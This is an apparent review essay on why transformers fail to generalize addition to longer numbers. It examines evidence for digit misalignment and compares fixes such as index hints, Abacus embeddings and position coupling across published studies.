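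Hattie Zhou and colleagues also apply the conjecture to an older result, though only after the fact. Lee and colleagues withheld the digit 5 from one digit position during training, and their model still correctly answered many sums with a 5 in that position. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortest program treats all digits alike, but that would not explain why the model lost accuracy on those sums.

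### Is a short program enough?

Whether short programs are easy to learn is a separate question. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer with random initial weights probably mixes many computations together chaotically until training finds one worth improving. If so, a task may have a short program that training does not easily find.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Cheng (2025) tested the conjecture on a much wider range of tasks. Software generated short RASP-L programs, and Cheng trained transformers on 137 of the resulting tasks. Exact-match accuracy at unfamiliar lengths was close to zero, and Cheng concluded that the evidence did not support the conjecture.

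It is less damaging than it sounds, because Cheng's programs described the whole output sequence, whereas the conjecture concerns programs for the next token. The simplest program of Cheng's kind returns its input unchanged. For a transformer, that means copying a string of 0s and 1s, which the conjecture classes as hard. The thesis is also inconsistent about which lengths the models saw in training.

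Cheng's results show how much the output format matters. When a model had to give the most frequent token once, it was 98% accurate on inputs of 41 to 50 tokens. When it had to repeat that token as many times as there were tokens in the input, accuracy fell to 0%, but rose to 93% when Cheng fixed the output at the correct length. Cheng also inserted unique marker words into all the tasks and found no improvement. Markers evidently don't help with every task, which is some reason to think their benefit for addition problems depends on what they mark.

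More recent work mostly uses C-RASP, a related language with formal guarantees. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes it as the most predictive approach its authors know of.

Even a correct forecast would not show how the trained model adds. Hattie Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological" rather than "mechanistic", meaning that it concerns which tasks models generalize on, not what happens inside them. They do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble the RASP-L program. For counting, they tested trained models on random sequences and found that their behavior largely matched the intended algorithm, but they report no similar check for addition.

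Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) examined the mechanism directly in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They rewrote small trained transformers as very long programs in a RASP-like language, then removed every part that made little difference to the output. They counted this as a success if the shortened program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The method worked for the models that generalized on eight algorithmic tasks and failed for models that did not generalize. It also worked on 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow fixed rules) on which models generalized, and on none of the three on which they did not.

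For copying distinct tokens, the extracted program found an earlier copy of the current token and output what came after it. Index hints rely on the same kind of lookup, and the extracted program shows that transformers can learn it in a form that works at longer lengths. Huang and colleagues discuss programs for tasks such as copying, sorting and counting, but not for addition with hints. Swapping the markers within one number, as in the earlier example of 653 + 49, would show whether a model given hints matches the markers.

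## What evidence showed that models misalign digits?

Hattie Zhou and colleagues wrote out a program for addition and used it to identify position arithmetic as the main obstacle. Other researchers had been reaching similar conclusions from experiments since 2021. Most compared scores with and without extra position information, some also examined wrong answers, and one pair of researchers looked inside a trained model. Wrong answers and a model's internals are more direct evidence of misalignment than scores, because many other faults could also lower scores.

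### Labels for place value

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, fine-tuned the language model T5 on 1,000 addition examples, using several ways of writing numbers. One put spaces between the digits, so 832 became "8 3 2". Another added the place value after each digit, as in "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", where 10e2 stands for hundreds. In the main experiment, the test numbers had no more digits than those in training.

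When only spaces separated the digits, accuracy fell as the numbers grew and reached zero at 15 digits, but it stayed close to 100% when the digits had place-value labels. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that digits with the same place value appear at different positions in different examples, so the model has to count the digits to the right of each one, which gets harder as numbers grow.

The misalignment explanation was proposed after the fact to account for scores, and it fits some of the other results better than others. Padding all numbers to the same length, which gives each place value a fixed position, raised 15-digit accuracy to about 20%. The researchers thought underscores between the digits might help the model count, but accuracy stayed at zero. With 10 million training examples, the model with spaced digits scored over 99.9% on sums of up to 30 digits. So the labels made addition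 much easier to learn, but the model could learn to find matching digits without them.

The labels also did little for length generalization unless training included very long numbers. Models trained with labels on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit numbers. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, reached 98.8% accuracy on 60-digit numbers after training on up to 50 digits.

The errors on longer sums are more informative because they indicate that a model can misalign digits even when every digit has an explicit label. A model trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60 wrote the labels correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped ten columns to 10e27, a label it had seen in training, and continued to the end. Nogueira and colleagues saw this skipping across model sizes and training lengths.

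### Relative positions after five-digit training

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models on numbers of up to five digits and compared position encodings. The models were encoder-only, so they produced all the answer digits at once. With absolute position embeddings, the best model scored 3.1% on six-digit sums, and every model scored zero on ten-digit sums. With relative encodings, the best scores were 99.9% on ten digits, 98.3% on 15 and 21.3% on 20, although one version of relative encoding reached only 22.5% on ten digits.

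These scores show that position encoding matters, but not why. Jelassi and colleagues considered whether relative encodings work better because they help each digit find its neighbor and so pass on carries. They rejected this explanation because the models with absolute embeddings also failed at addition without carries, where 99 + 35 = 24, while the relative ones succeeded.

The errors on these carry-free sums point to a fault other than misalignment. The absolute models almost always got the five leftmost digits right, so they had matched the digits in those columns. They seem to have learned a separate rule for each of those positions but none for the sixth. Alignment was also fairly easy in this setup because Jelassi and colleagues padded all the numbers to a common length, so the matching digits of two equally long numbers were always the same distance apart.

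Untrained positions were again only part of the explanation. A model with absolute embeddings scored 73.3% on ten-digit numbers when the task was addition modulo 100, which requires only the last two digits of each number. Presumably it could often find the right digits in unfamiliar positions. Jelassi and colleagues concluded that changes in answer length were an important part of the problem.

Carries did matter for the models that used relative positions. Almost all their wrong answers on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, including two in a row.

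### Random gaps between digits

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to add numbers of two to ten digits with the working written out. Each step gave the incoming carry and the two digits in the column, such as 0 + 9 + 1 = 10. The model got none of the 11-digit test sums right. It typically left out some digits and wrote only ten steps.

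One printed failure shows the model misaligning digits as it adds 90894030287 and 67924160281. It correctly began with 7 + 1. Its next step should have been 8 + 8, but it wrote 2 + 8, combining the hundreds digit of the first number with the tens digit of the second. It then moved on to the thousands and paired all the remaining digits correctly. The other printed 11-digit failure also goes wrong at the second step. These are only two examples, but unlike a score of zero, they show what the model did wrong.

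Shen and colleagues suspected that the model was relying too heavily on absolute positions, so they inserted spaces at random between characters in the training data. Accuracy on 11-digit sums, one digit longer than those in training, rose from 0% to 99%, but it was only 9% on 12 digits and 0% on 13. In the one 12-digit failure they print, the model began the second step and then produced only spaces, which isn't a misalignment.

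A more repetitive way of writing out the steps did better, scoring 96% on 12-digit numbers and 55% on 13-digit numbers. Before each step, the model rewrote the digits it had not yet added, with the next pair at the front of the two numbers, so it did not have to search for that pair. This format helped only when the researchers started from a pretrained model.

An experiment on sums of familiar length gives better evidence that models rely on absolute positions. Shen and colleagues trained a model on plain sums and on dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. The dialogues included few four- and five-digit sums. The model scored 98% on plain five-digit sums but only 12% on five-digit sums in dialogue, where the digits appear at different positions in the text. Training on plain sums with random gaps raised the dialogue score to 82%.

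Shen and colleagues also replaced the position embeddings with random tags. A tag helps a model distinguish one 7 from another but contains no information about place value. On longer sums, the tags helped about as much as the repetitive working did. This suggests that part of the difficulty was keeping track of individual digits, which a model might do without representing their columns.

### Neighboring digits on 11-digit sums

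The most direct report of misalignment comes from Yongchao Zhou and colleagues in 2024. They trained models on sums of up to ten digits, without index hints, and examined their errors on 11-digit sums. The models often added digits next to the correct ones. In 653 + 149, for example, such a model might add the 3 to the 4 instead of the 9. Misalignment would produce errors like these, but the paper doesn't say how many of the errors were of this kind.

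The researchers also sorted wrong predictions by whether they involved a carry, without linking this analysis to the 11-digit test. Errors were about as common without carries as with them, so they concluded that carries were not a major obstacle. About half the columns in a long sum of random digits receive a carry, so we would expect a roughly even split if carries made no difference. But random sums seldom contain long chains of carries, so this analysis would probably miss a weakness in handling such chains.

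The contrast with Jelassi and colleagues may come from how the models produced their digits. Yongchao Zhou's models mostly used the reversed format, in which each step needs only the carry from the previous column. Jelassi's models produced every digit at once, so each digit might depend on carries from several columns away.

### The repair that failed

After seeing the misaligned additions, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues tried writing the matching digits side by side, starting with the ones. In this format, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes "39, 54, 60 = 207", so the model no longer has to match the digits across the two numbers.

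The new format did not improve length generalization, as it should have if pairing had been the main difficulty. According to the paper, it only shifted the error to neighboring output positions, which presumably means the model wrote a column's result one place too early or too late.

The model still failed when the format showed it which two digits go together. This is evidence against the simplest alignment account, in which the model can add correctly once it has that information. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues instead attributed the failure to a more general inability to identify exact positions. On that view, the paired format matches the two input digits with each other, but the model still has to match the pair with the right place in the answer.

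The broader diagnosis, that models tend to lose their place, could also explain other failures. Nogueira's model skipped ten columns despite having labels, Shen's model left out a step, and Hattie Zhou's models failed to copy a long string of 0s and 1s, which involves no addition. However, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues broadened their diagnosis only after a fix based on the narrower one had failed, so the paired-digit result can't count as a successful prediction of the broader one.

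The test was also flawed because the distance from an answer digit to its pair changed from column to column. In the paired format, each column takes up three tokens in the question (two digits and a comma) but only one in the answer, so the distance shrinks by two tokens with each column. Reversing and padding all three numbers keeps it constant. The paired format made it easier to match the inputs with each other but probably harder to match them with the answer. Its failure shows that placing paired digits next to each other is not enough, but it doesn't show that alignment was unimportant.

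### From 40 digits to 100

Index hints label the answer digits as well as the inputs. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined them with three other techniques:

- FIRE, the relative encoding that scales distances by the current position
- randomized positions, to prevent the model from relying on the positions and distances in its training data
- the reversed format.

The models had 25 million parameters and were trained on sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs scored over 98% on 100-digit sums, the longest that any text-based transformer had handled at the time. With the other position encodings tested, accuracy declined visibly beyond 60 digits, and the models tended to end their answers too early.

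Without the hints, no position encoding produced good length generalization. Models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which they had trained on, although they had done reasonably well when training stopped at ten digits. So models can have difficulty finding digits even at lengths they have trained on.

The reach of the full recipe depended heavily on the training length:

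| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers the model could add | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The alignment explanation does not account for this pattern. Hints mark the columns just as clearly in ten-digit sums as in 40-digit ones, so a model whose only problem was alignment should have gained something at every training length. A shortage of examples does not obviously explain the pattern either, since the ten-digit models had a dataset four times as large. A wider range of lengths may rule out more shortcuts, as the diversity condition in the RASP-L conjecture would suggest, but nobody had predicted these ratios.

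Results also varied widely between runs. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and were perfect on lengths seen in training, but their accuracy on longer sums differed greatly. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect, and accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during a single run. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, describe a range from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90.

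The headline score therefore shows what the recipe makes possible but gives little information about a typical run. All ten models had the same hints, so the hints can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Stronger regularization, which discourages overfitting, reduced the variation only modestly. Larger models were not consistently better. One model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums and outperformed a model with 268 million.

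The researchers gave a reason for each ingredient in the recipe, but they found the combination by testing many position encodings and data formats. Some interactions would have been hard to predict. For example, random spacing slightly helped two of the encodings but markedly hurt FIRE and NoPE. The recipe's success is therefore only weak evidence for the researchers' reasons.

### Inside a model that aligns digits correctly

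Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, directly examined which digits a model reads. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer. The task was five-digit addition, with the answer's digits in the ordinary order.

The heads read one pair of matching digits at a time, moving through the columns from left to right, starting at the equals sign. To produce the thousands digit, one head read the two thousands digits and computed their sum without carries. A second read the hundreds digits and checked whether they totaled exactly 9 or produced a carry. A third checked the tens digits for a carry. Quirke and Barez believe that the feedforward block then combined the three results, but they did not test this.

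The researchers tested the heads by replacing each one's output with its average. On sums without carries, removing the head that adds the current column in this way raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Disabling all the heads at one step usually made a single answer digit wrong, the one the model was computing at that step. So the answer depended on what the heads read.

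Quirke and Barez also predicted from their analysis that if the model uses only the two columns to the right of a digit, it should miss carries that come from further away. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the hundreds and the tens both total 9, so the thousands digit depends on the carry from the ones, which are three columns away and outside the range the model uses. They report that experiments confirmed this weakness.

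This model lined up its digits correctly but failed on carries. However, every number had exactly five digits, including any leading zeros, so each place value always had the same position. The model could have learned which positions to attend to without learning anything more general about columns. Quirke and Barez found the same attention pattern in 10- and 15-digit models, but they trained those models separately. Their results explain how a model can align digits at a fixed length, but not what its heads would attend to in a longer sum. For models that fail, the evidence of misalignment still consists of scores and a few described errors.

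Later designers of position schemes made little use of this work. McLeish and colleagues based Abacus embeddings on earlier models' poor results, their own first experiments and how people line up columns by hand. Cho and colleagues derived position coupling from the structure of addition, and they cite Quirke and Barez only for comparison with the attention patterns in their own trained model. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) also starts from the task and uses the same position vectors for positions that play equivalent roles. Index hints come closest to an exception because their designers had induction heads in mind, but induction heads came from research on circuits in language models, not from the study of how a network adds.

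## What do Abacus embeddings change, and what did they achieve?

Index hints put column labels into the text, which roughly doubles the number of tokens in the input and output. Abacus embeddings supply the same information without extra tokens. McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a learned vector according to its place within its own number, so the ones digits of both inputs and the answer share one vector, the tens digits share another, and so on. Their models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and could then add 120-digit numbers, which are six times as long. The best earlier result reached 2.5 times the training length.

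### Numbering the digits

Abacus embeddings need one token per digit and numbers written in reverse, with the ones digit first. Software counts each digit's position from the start of its number, so positions match place values only if every number starts with its ones digit. In the usual order, 653 starts with its hundreds digit and 49 with its tens digit. The numbers don't need padding to equal length.

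When reversed, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 356 + 94 = 207:

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus index in testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Abacus index in training, starting from 38 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 0 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 38 | 39 | 40 |

After the model writes the 2, it has to produce the tens digit. The 2 has index 1, so the model should look for the digits with index 2, which are the 5 and the 4. The digits it needs always have an index one higher than that of the digit it has just written, however long the numbers are. The software also numbers the answer digits as they appear, so the model never has to write a label.

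Each index has its own learned vector. If numbering always started at 1, a model trained on 20-digit numbers would have no trained vectors for digits past the 20th. McLeish and colleagues therefore draw a random starting index, or offset, from 1 to 100 for each training batch (the group of examples used for one update of the model) and apply it to every number in the batch. In testing, numbering starts at 1. Ruoss and colleagues had also randomized positions, but they left gaps of random size between them, while Abacus indices always increase by one from each column to the next.

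The maximum offset also limits how long a sum the model can handle. The sum of two 20-digit numbers can have 21 digits. At the maximum offset, these digits have indices 100 to 120, so vector 121 is never trained. The sum of two 120-digit numbers can need that vector, so McLeish and colleagues raised the maximum offset to 101 to test the model on such numbers.

Vectors near the limit are also trained less often. Vector 60 can occur with any offset from 40 to 60, but vector 120 occurs only with offset 100 in 21-digit answers.

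### Addition results

McLeish and colleagues trained their models from scratch on 20 million sums, with all pairs of lengths up to 20 digits equally common. Each model trained on one GPU for a day. The main test used 100 sums for every pair of lengths up to 100 digits, scored by exact match. The researchers report the average of three runs, whereas Yongchao Zhou and colleagues had reported the best of ten.

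A standard 16-layer transformer with Abacus embeddings scored 92.9% on sums outside the training range, far ahead of the same design with FIRE or NoPE. General-purpose encodings scored much lower in a later paper, *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025), which used the version of this dataset with numbers of up to 40 digits. FIRE scored 26.98%, and the paper's new encoding scored about 33%, a relative improvement of 21.6%. The training setups may differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

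Two changes to the network raised the Abacus score from 92.9% to 99.1%. Input injection adds the original token vectors again at each layer, so later layers can still access the digits directly. Looping runs the same layers more than once. The best looped model ran eight layers twice, with 64 million parameters, about half as many as the 16-layer model. Looping accounts for only part of the improvement. McLeish and colleagues report that input injection can halve the errors, and that the looped model made half as many errors as an unlooped one with input injection.

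Together, the two changes removed 87% of the remaining errors without giving the model any more information about columns, so a lack of column labels did not cause those errors. Looped models also outperformed the other architectures with FIRE and with NoPE in tests on the 40-digit data, so the benefit of looping doesn't depend on Abacus embeddings.

In the test on longer numbers, all five looped models scored at least 95% when adding two equally long numbers of up to 120 digits. Their results were much more consistent than Yongchao Zhou's results with index hints.

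The researchers also tried maximum offsets of 25, 50, 75 and 100, and as expected, the models handled longer numbers as the offset increased. With training on longer numbers and larger offsets, the best result was 6.8 times the training length, or 204 digits after training on 30. With a maximum offset of 175, 204 would also be the last index given to the 30th digit in training. The models had trouble with the very highest indices, which the researchers attribute to those indices being trained infrequently.

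The limit on length confirms that the models depend on the Abacus vectors, but it does not show that they use the vectors to align digits. Although the limit is the most precise prediction that could be made about Abacus embeddings before training a model, it would hold whatever the vectors were for, because a model cannot make use of an untrained vector.

### Why did Abacus go further than index hints?

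McLeish and colleagues also trained models with index hints and randomized FIRE on sums of up to 20 digits. Their results were similar to earlier work, where models trained on that length could add numbers of about 25 digits. Hints and Abacus embeddings mark the same columns, so alignment alone can't explain why models reached about 25 digits with hints and 120 with Abacus embeddings.

One likely reason is that a model using hints has to write the correct marker before each answer digit, and it can skip a marker, as Nogueira's model did, or repeat one. With Abacus embeddings, the software counts the digits instead. This fits the broader diagnosis that models lose track of digit positions, and it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the model not having to count. Hints also seem less reliable in general. *Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of how language models handle numbers, reports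 that they did not work for its models.

### Alignment without carrying

If Abacus embeddings work by aligning digits, they should also help with a task that requires alignment but no carrying. An appendix to the paper describes such a task, a simplified bitwise OR. The model receives two strings, such as 001 and 00000, and the shorter one contains a single 1. It must output a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place, here 00100. After training on strings of up to 20 symbols, models with Abacus embeddings generalized further than models with FIRE or NoPE in all three network designs.

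This is the paper's best evidence for the alignment explanation. However, accuracy was lower than on addition, which is odd if aligning digits is the harder part of adding. Most wrong answers had one zero too many or too few. The researchers suggest that models have difficulty writing the same token many times in a row, but they proposed this after seeing the results. Training may also have been inadequate, since the OR models trained for one hour instead of 24, and there are only about 3,000 different problems with strings of up to 20 symbols.

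### Subtraction and multiplication

Models trained on an even mix of addition and subtraction generalized to longer numbers on both. We would expect this if the alignment explanation is right, because subtraction also works column by column.

Unlike addition, multiplication combines digits from different columns. In 23 × 14 = 322, the tens digit of the answer depends on 3 × 1, 2 × 4 and a carry from the ones. A model with Abacus embeddings would have to find pairs of digits whose indices add up to the right total, not just pairs with equal indices. Under Hattie Zhou's conjecture, this kind of position arithmetic is hard to learn, so we would expect the embeddings to help less with longer products than with longer sums.

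McLeish and colleagues trained looped models to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits, using eight times as much computing power as for addition. Accuracy was nearly perfect with Abacus embeddings, while models with FIRE had trouble with the longest problems. Because this result is for lengths within the training range, it shows that the embeddings made multiplication easier to learn, but it doesn't demonstrate the length generalization that the paper lists among its contributions.

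*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* later reported the first such generalization on multiplication, to two or three times the training length. Its models wrote out intermediate steps and used a multi-level version of position coupling, a scheme similar to Abacus that other researchers developed at about the same time.

### Longer numbers and longer lists

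The sorting experiment separates two ways in which a problem can grow. The model received a list of reversed numbers, each with a letter, and had to write the letters in ascending order of the numbers. Training used lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. The tests then used longer numbers, longer lists or both. These are the exact-match scores for a standard eight-layer transformer:

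| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.32% | 68.63% | 67.28% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.35% | 9.67% | 21.11% |
| Both up to 20 | 14.65% | 9.78% | 16.91% |
| Both up to 30 | 3.73% | 2.65% | 4.48% |

On sorting, Abacus embeddings beat FIRE when only the numbers were longer but did worse on the other three tests. The paper nevertheless calls their performance "superior".

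The alignment explanation implies a split of this kind. To compare two numbers, a model has to compare digits with the same place value, and Abacus embeddings mark those digits in numbers of any length. They don't indicate where a number is in the list, because the position count restarts with each number, but FIRE encodes distances across the list. Used together, the two encodings come close to the better individual score on each of the first two tests, as we would expect if they supply different information.

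The paper introduces the two kinds of growth as separate tests and reports the scores, but it doesn't predict or explain this split. The researchers apparently did not use the sorting results to develop the alignment explanation, so the split is some evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if someone had predicted the split from the explanation before seeing the scores. The explanation also implies only the direction of the difference, not its size. A smaller loss on longer lists, or none, would have fit it easily, but a gain on longer lists and a loss on longer numbers would have been hard to reconcile with it.

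Looping helped a lot with addition but had mixed effects on sorting. When both the lists and the numbers were longer, looped models with both encodings sorted 2.60% of lists correctly, compared with 4.48% for standard models. But they identified the smallest number 68.51% of the time, compared with 49.73% for standard models.

### A hypothesis with a design rationale

McLeish and colleagues hypothesize that representing the place value of each digit is a bigger obstacle for transformers than the addition itself. One reason they give is that standard models had failed even with reversed numbers and millions of examples.

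It therefore seems fairly clear that the failures came first, then the hypothesis and the embeddings, and then the main results. The hypothesis motivated the design but didn't predict a specific score, so 70% outside the training range would have supported it about as well as 92.9%. The paper also says the researchers used additional computing time to test and design the experiments, so they may have adjusted details of the method along the way.

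The claim that alignment is the bigger obstacle implies that most of the errors should disappear once the digits have labels, and they did. It is also reasonable to treat aligning digits and adding them as separate skills. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) points out that a model may know every rule for adding single digits and still fail when the same numbers appear in a different layout.

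The main experiments lack a control that removes only the alignment. One such control would draw a separate random offset for each number in a sum. The model would still train on the same vectors, and consecutive digits would still have consecutive indices, but digits in the same column would no longer share an index. If accuracy on long sums then collapsed, that would be good evidence that the accuracy had depended on the shared index. Comparisons with FIRE and NoPE can't show this, because those encodings differ from Abacus in several ways at once. The paper also shows how a looped model's answer changes from one pass to the next, but this doesn't reveal which digits the model reads.

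### Later uses

An independent programmer only partly reproduced the addition result. *Notes on Teaching Transformers Arithmetic* (2025) describes a model with a single layer that ran 16 times, the weakest of the looped designs in the original paper. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model got all 100 test sums of two 20-digit numbers right. Its accuracy averaged 61.3% over all pairs of lengths up to 40 digits. A quarter of those pairs are within the training range, so accuracy outside it was probably about 50%.

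The programmer blames the single-layer design and a larger table of position vectors, which would have given each vector less training. The second reason is doubtful, because the published code draws offsets from a range of 100, as the original did, and so never uses most of the extra vectors. The code also adds the position vectors inside every layer instead of once at the start, and it uses much smaller batches. Any of these differences could have affected the outcome, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether the original result is reliable.

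*FoNE* (2025) combined Abacus embeddings with fixed digit vectors built from sine and cosine values, which replaced the learned vectors for the digits 0 to 9. In models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested on up to 50, the combination consistently outperformed Abacus embeddings alone across several random seeds. So the way a model represents digits also affects how well it generalizes to longer numbers, even when the columns have labels.

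Using Abacus embeddings in a large language model is harder because the model would have to read every digit as a separate token and handle all numbers in reverse. McLeish and colleagues found that Abacus embeddings improved addition when combined with FIRE or with RoPE, which many language models use, but they did not test any natural-language tasks. Adding the embeddings to an already trained model may also hurt its performance. *Number Cookbook* found that performance dropped substantially after changes to the position encoding, tokenizer or number format of a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

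In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) had more success with Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained model with about 0.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on sums of up to 20 digits in three ways. The first used plain text. The second added a vector representing each number's value and trained the model to track features such as columns and carries. The third used Abacus-style positions.

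| Fine-tuning method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Number vectors and extra training signals | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Abacus-style positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

Abacus-style positions helped most at 23 and 24 digits, although the number vectors gave better results within the training range. Barman and colleagues argue that the Abacus scheme encodes how digits line up but provides no procedure for carrying, and they take the remaining failures as a sign that alignment isn't enough. They may be right, but they fine-tuned on only 50,000 examples, compared with the 20 million that McLeish and colleagues used, so too little training could also explain why accuracy fell so soon.

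## What does position coupling change, and does the trained model use it as intended?

At about the same time as McLeish and colleagues, Cho and colleagues independently developed position coupling, which gives the same position ID to tokens that are related in a task, such as the ones digits of two numbers and of their sum. For addition, it is almost identical to McLeish and colleagues' Abacus embeddings, which also number digits by column, but Cho and colleagues studied different questions. They trained a control without the coupling, proved that a one-layer network with coupled IDs can add very long numbers, and compared that network's attention with a trained model's.

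### One ID for each column

Position coupling keeps the learned vectors of an absolute position embedding but changes which position ID each token gets. It divides an addition problem into three groups of neighboring tokens: the first number with the plus sign, the second number, and the equals sign with the answer. It numbers the tokens in each group so that digits with the same place value have the same ID.

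Unlike McLeish and colleagues, Cho and colleagues reverse only the answer, and they pad the numbers with zeros. So 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. If the numbering starts at 6, the tokens have these IDs:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ID | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The ones digits (3, 9 and 2) share ID 8, the tens digits share 7 and the hundreds digits share 6. The IDs rise from left to right in the question and fall in the reversed answer. The answer's last token, a padding zero, has no partner in the question, so it takes the next free ID, 5. The plus and equals signs both take 9 because each is next to a digit with ID 8. The plus sign belongs to the first group because in the second it would have had ID 5, which would have paired it with the answer's last token.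 The start and end markers always have ID 0.

The starting number is random during training, as with Abacus embeddings. The main experiments used a maximum ID of 202, which is enough for 200 columns, the extra answer digit and the signs.

### From 30 digits to 200

Cho and colleagues trained their main models, which had one layer with four attention heads, on a million sums. They ran each experiment eight times, using four random seeds with each of two training sets. They counted a length as solved if the median exact-match accuracy in adding two numbers of that length was above 95%.

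| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers solved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 7.0 |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 6.75 |
| 30 digits | 200 digits (the longest tested) | 6.7 |
| 40 digits | 200 digits (the longest tested) | 5.0 |

The use of medians matters because Yongchao Zhou and colleagues had found large differences between random seeds. However, Cho and colleagues tested the version of the model from each training run that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. Someone who had only 30-digit sums could not have made that choice, and accuracy on long sums can fluctuate a lot during training. So the results show that a typical run produces a model that can add 200-digit numbers at some point, but they don't show that the model can still do so when training ends.

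The researchers also trained six-layer models with index hints, using their own code because the original was unavailable. After training on up to 30 digits, these models solved sums of no more than 50 digits and failed completely at 70 digits and above. This limit is close to the 45 digits that Yongchao Zhou's recipe reached from the same training length, so the new code probably did not make the hints perform worse.

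Position coupling lets models add longer numbers at every training length, as the alignment explanation implies, whereas hints gave no gain after training on 10 digits. But alignment doesn't explain why models trained on 10 digits fail beyond 70. The IDs mark the columns equally well in 71-digit sums, and random starting IDs in training had already trained the vectors these sums need.

One possible cause is that attention spreads more thinly over longer sequences. Suppose a head needs to read three tokens and gives every other token a thousandth as much weight as each of those three. The other tokens then take about 1% of the total weight by the end of a 10-digit sum (34 tokens) and 17% by the end of a 200-digit sum (604 tokens).

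Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, observed this effect in a much simpler task. They trained one-layer models to copy the token a fixed distance before the end of a sequence. With rotary embeddings (RoPE), attention peaked at the right token at every length tested. But when the target was the second-to-last token, accuracy fell from 100% to 83% as sequences grew from 12 to 48 tokens, because the other tokens received more of the attention weight. This is an after-the-fact explanation for position coupling, but researchers could test it by multiplying all the attention scores by a constant greater than 1, which would sharpen attention and should help a model trained on 10 digits get past 70 digits.

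Cho and colleagues reasoned that position coupling should help because addition depends on digit significance, and it gives the model that information directly. Generalizing to 40-digit additions would have been as consistent with this reasoning as generalizing to 200 digits was.

### A control that trains every position

Position coupling pairs matching digits, and its random starting IDs train all the position vectors that longer sums will need. The random starting IDs might have been enough by themselves.

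Singh and colleagues show that untrained position vectors can reduce accuracy almost to chance. In their copying task, models with learned absolute embeddings were perfect at lengths seen in training but about 7% accurate on longer sequences, where guessing would give 5%. Stretching or reusing the trained vectors at test time didn't help.

To separate the two changes, Cho and colleagues trained models with random-start APE, in which tokens have consecutive IDs, as in ordinary APE, but the first ID is random. In 653 + 049 = 2070, the three ones digits might have IDs 43, 47 and 49. This trains all the vectors but doesn't give matching digits the same ID.

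These models generalized poorly to longer sums, and so did models without position encoding. Training all the vectors therefore can't be the whole reason position coupling works.

This test could distinguish between the two explanations because they implied opposite results. But Cho and colleagues had good reason to know how it would turn out, because they designed the control to imitate earlier training by Hattie Zhou and colleagues. That work had trained every position vector by shifting the training sequences, and its models without hints had failed on longer sums.

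Each position vector also gets less training in the control than with position coupling. The control's ordinary numbering needs a separate ID for each of the 604 tokens in a 200-digit sum, while coupled numbering needs only 202 IDs.

An experiment with RoPE avoids this problem, because RoPE has no table of learned position vectors. Cho and colleagues trained 12-layer models on sums of up to 40 digits. With ordinary position numbers, the RoPE models failed as soon as the sums exceeded 40 digits. With rotation angles set by coupled IDs, they generalized much better, up to 100 digits. But the researchers also multiplied the angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5 during training, which may account for some of the gain.

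### A network built by hand

Coupled IDs make addition simple enough for one layer. Cho and colleagues proved that a decoder-only transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add any two numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits. Here d is the embedding dimension, the number of entries in each token's vector, and must be at least 21. The half-brackets mean rounding down. If d is 37, the exponent is 10 and the network can add numbers of up to 1,022 digits. If d is 512, as in the main trained models, the limit is about 2 × 10^74 digits.

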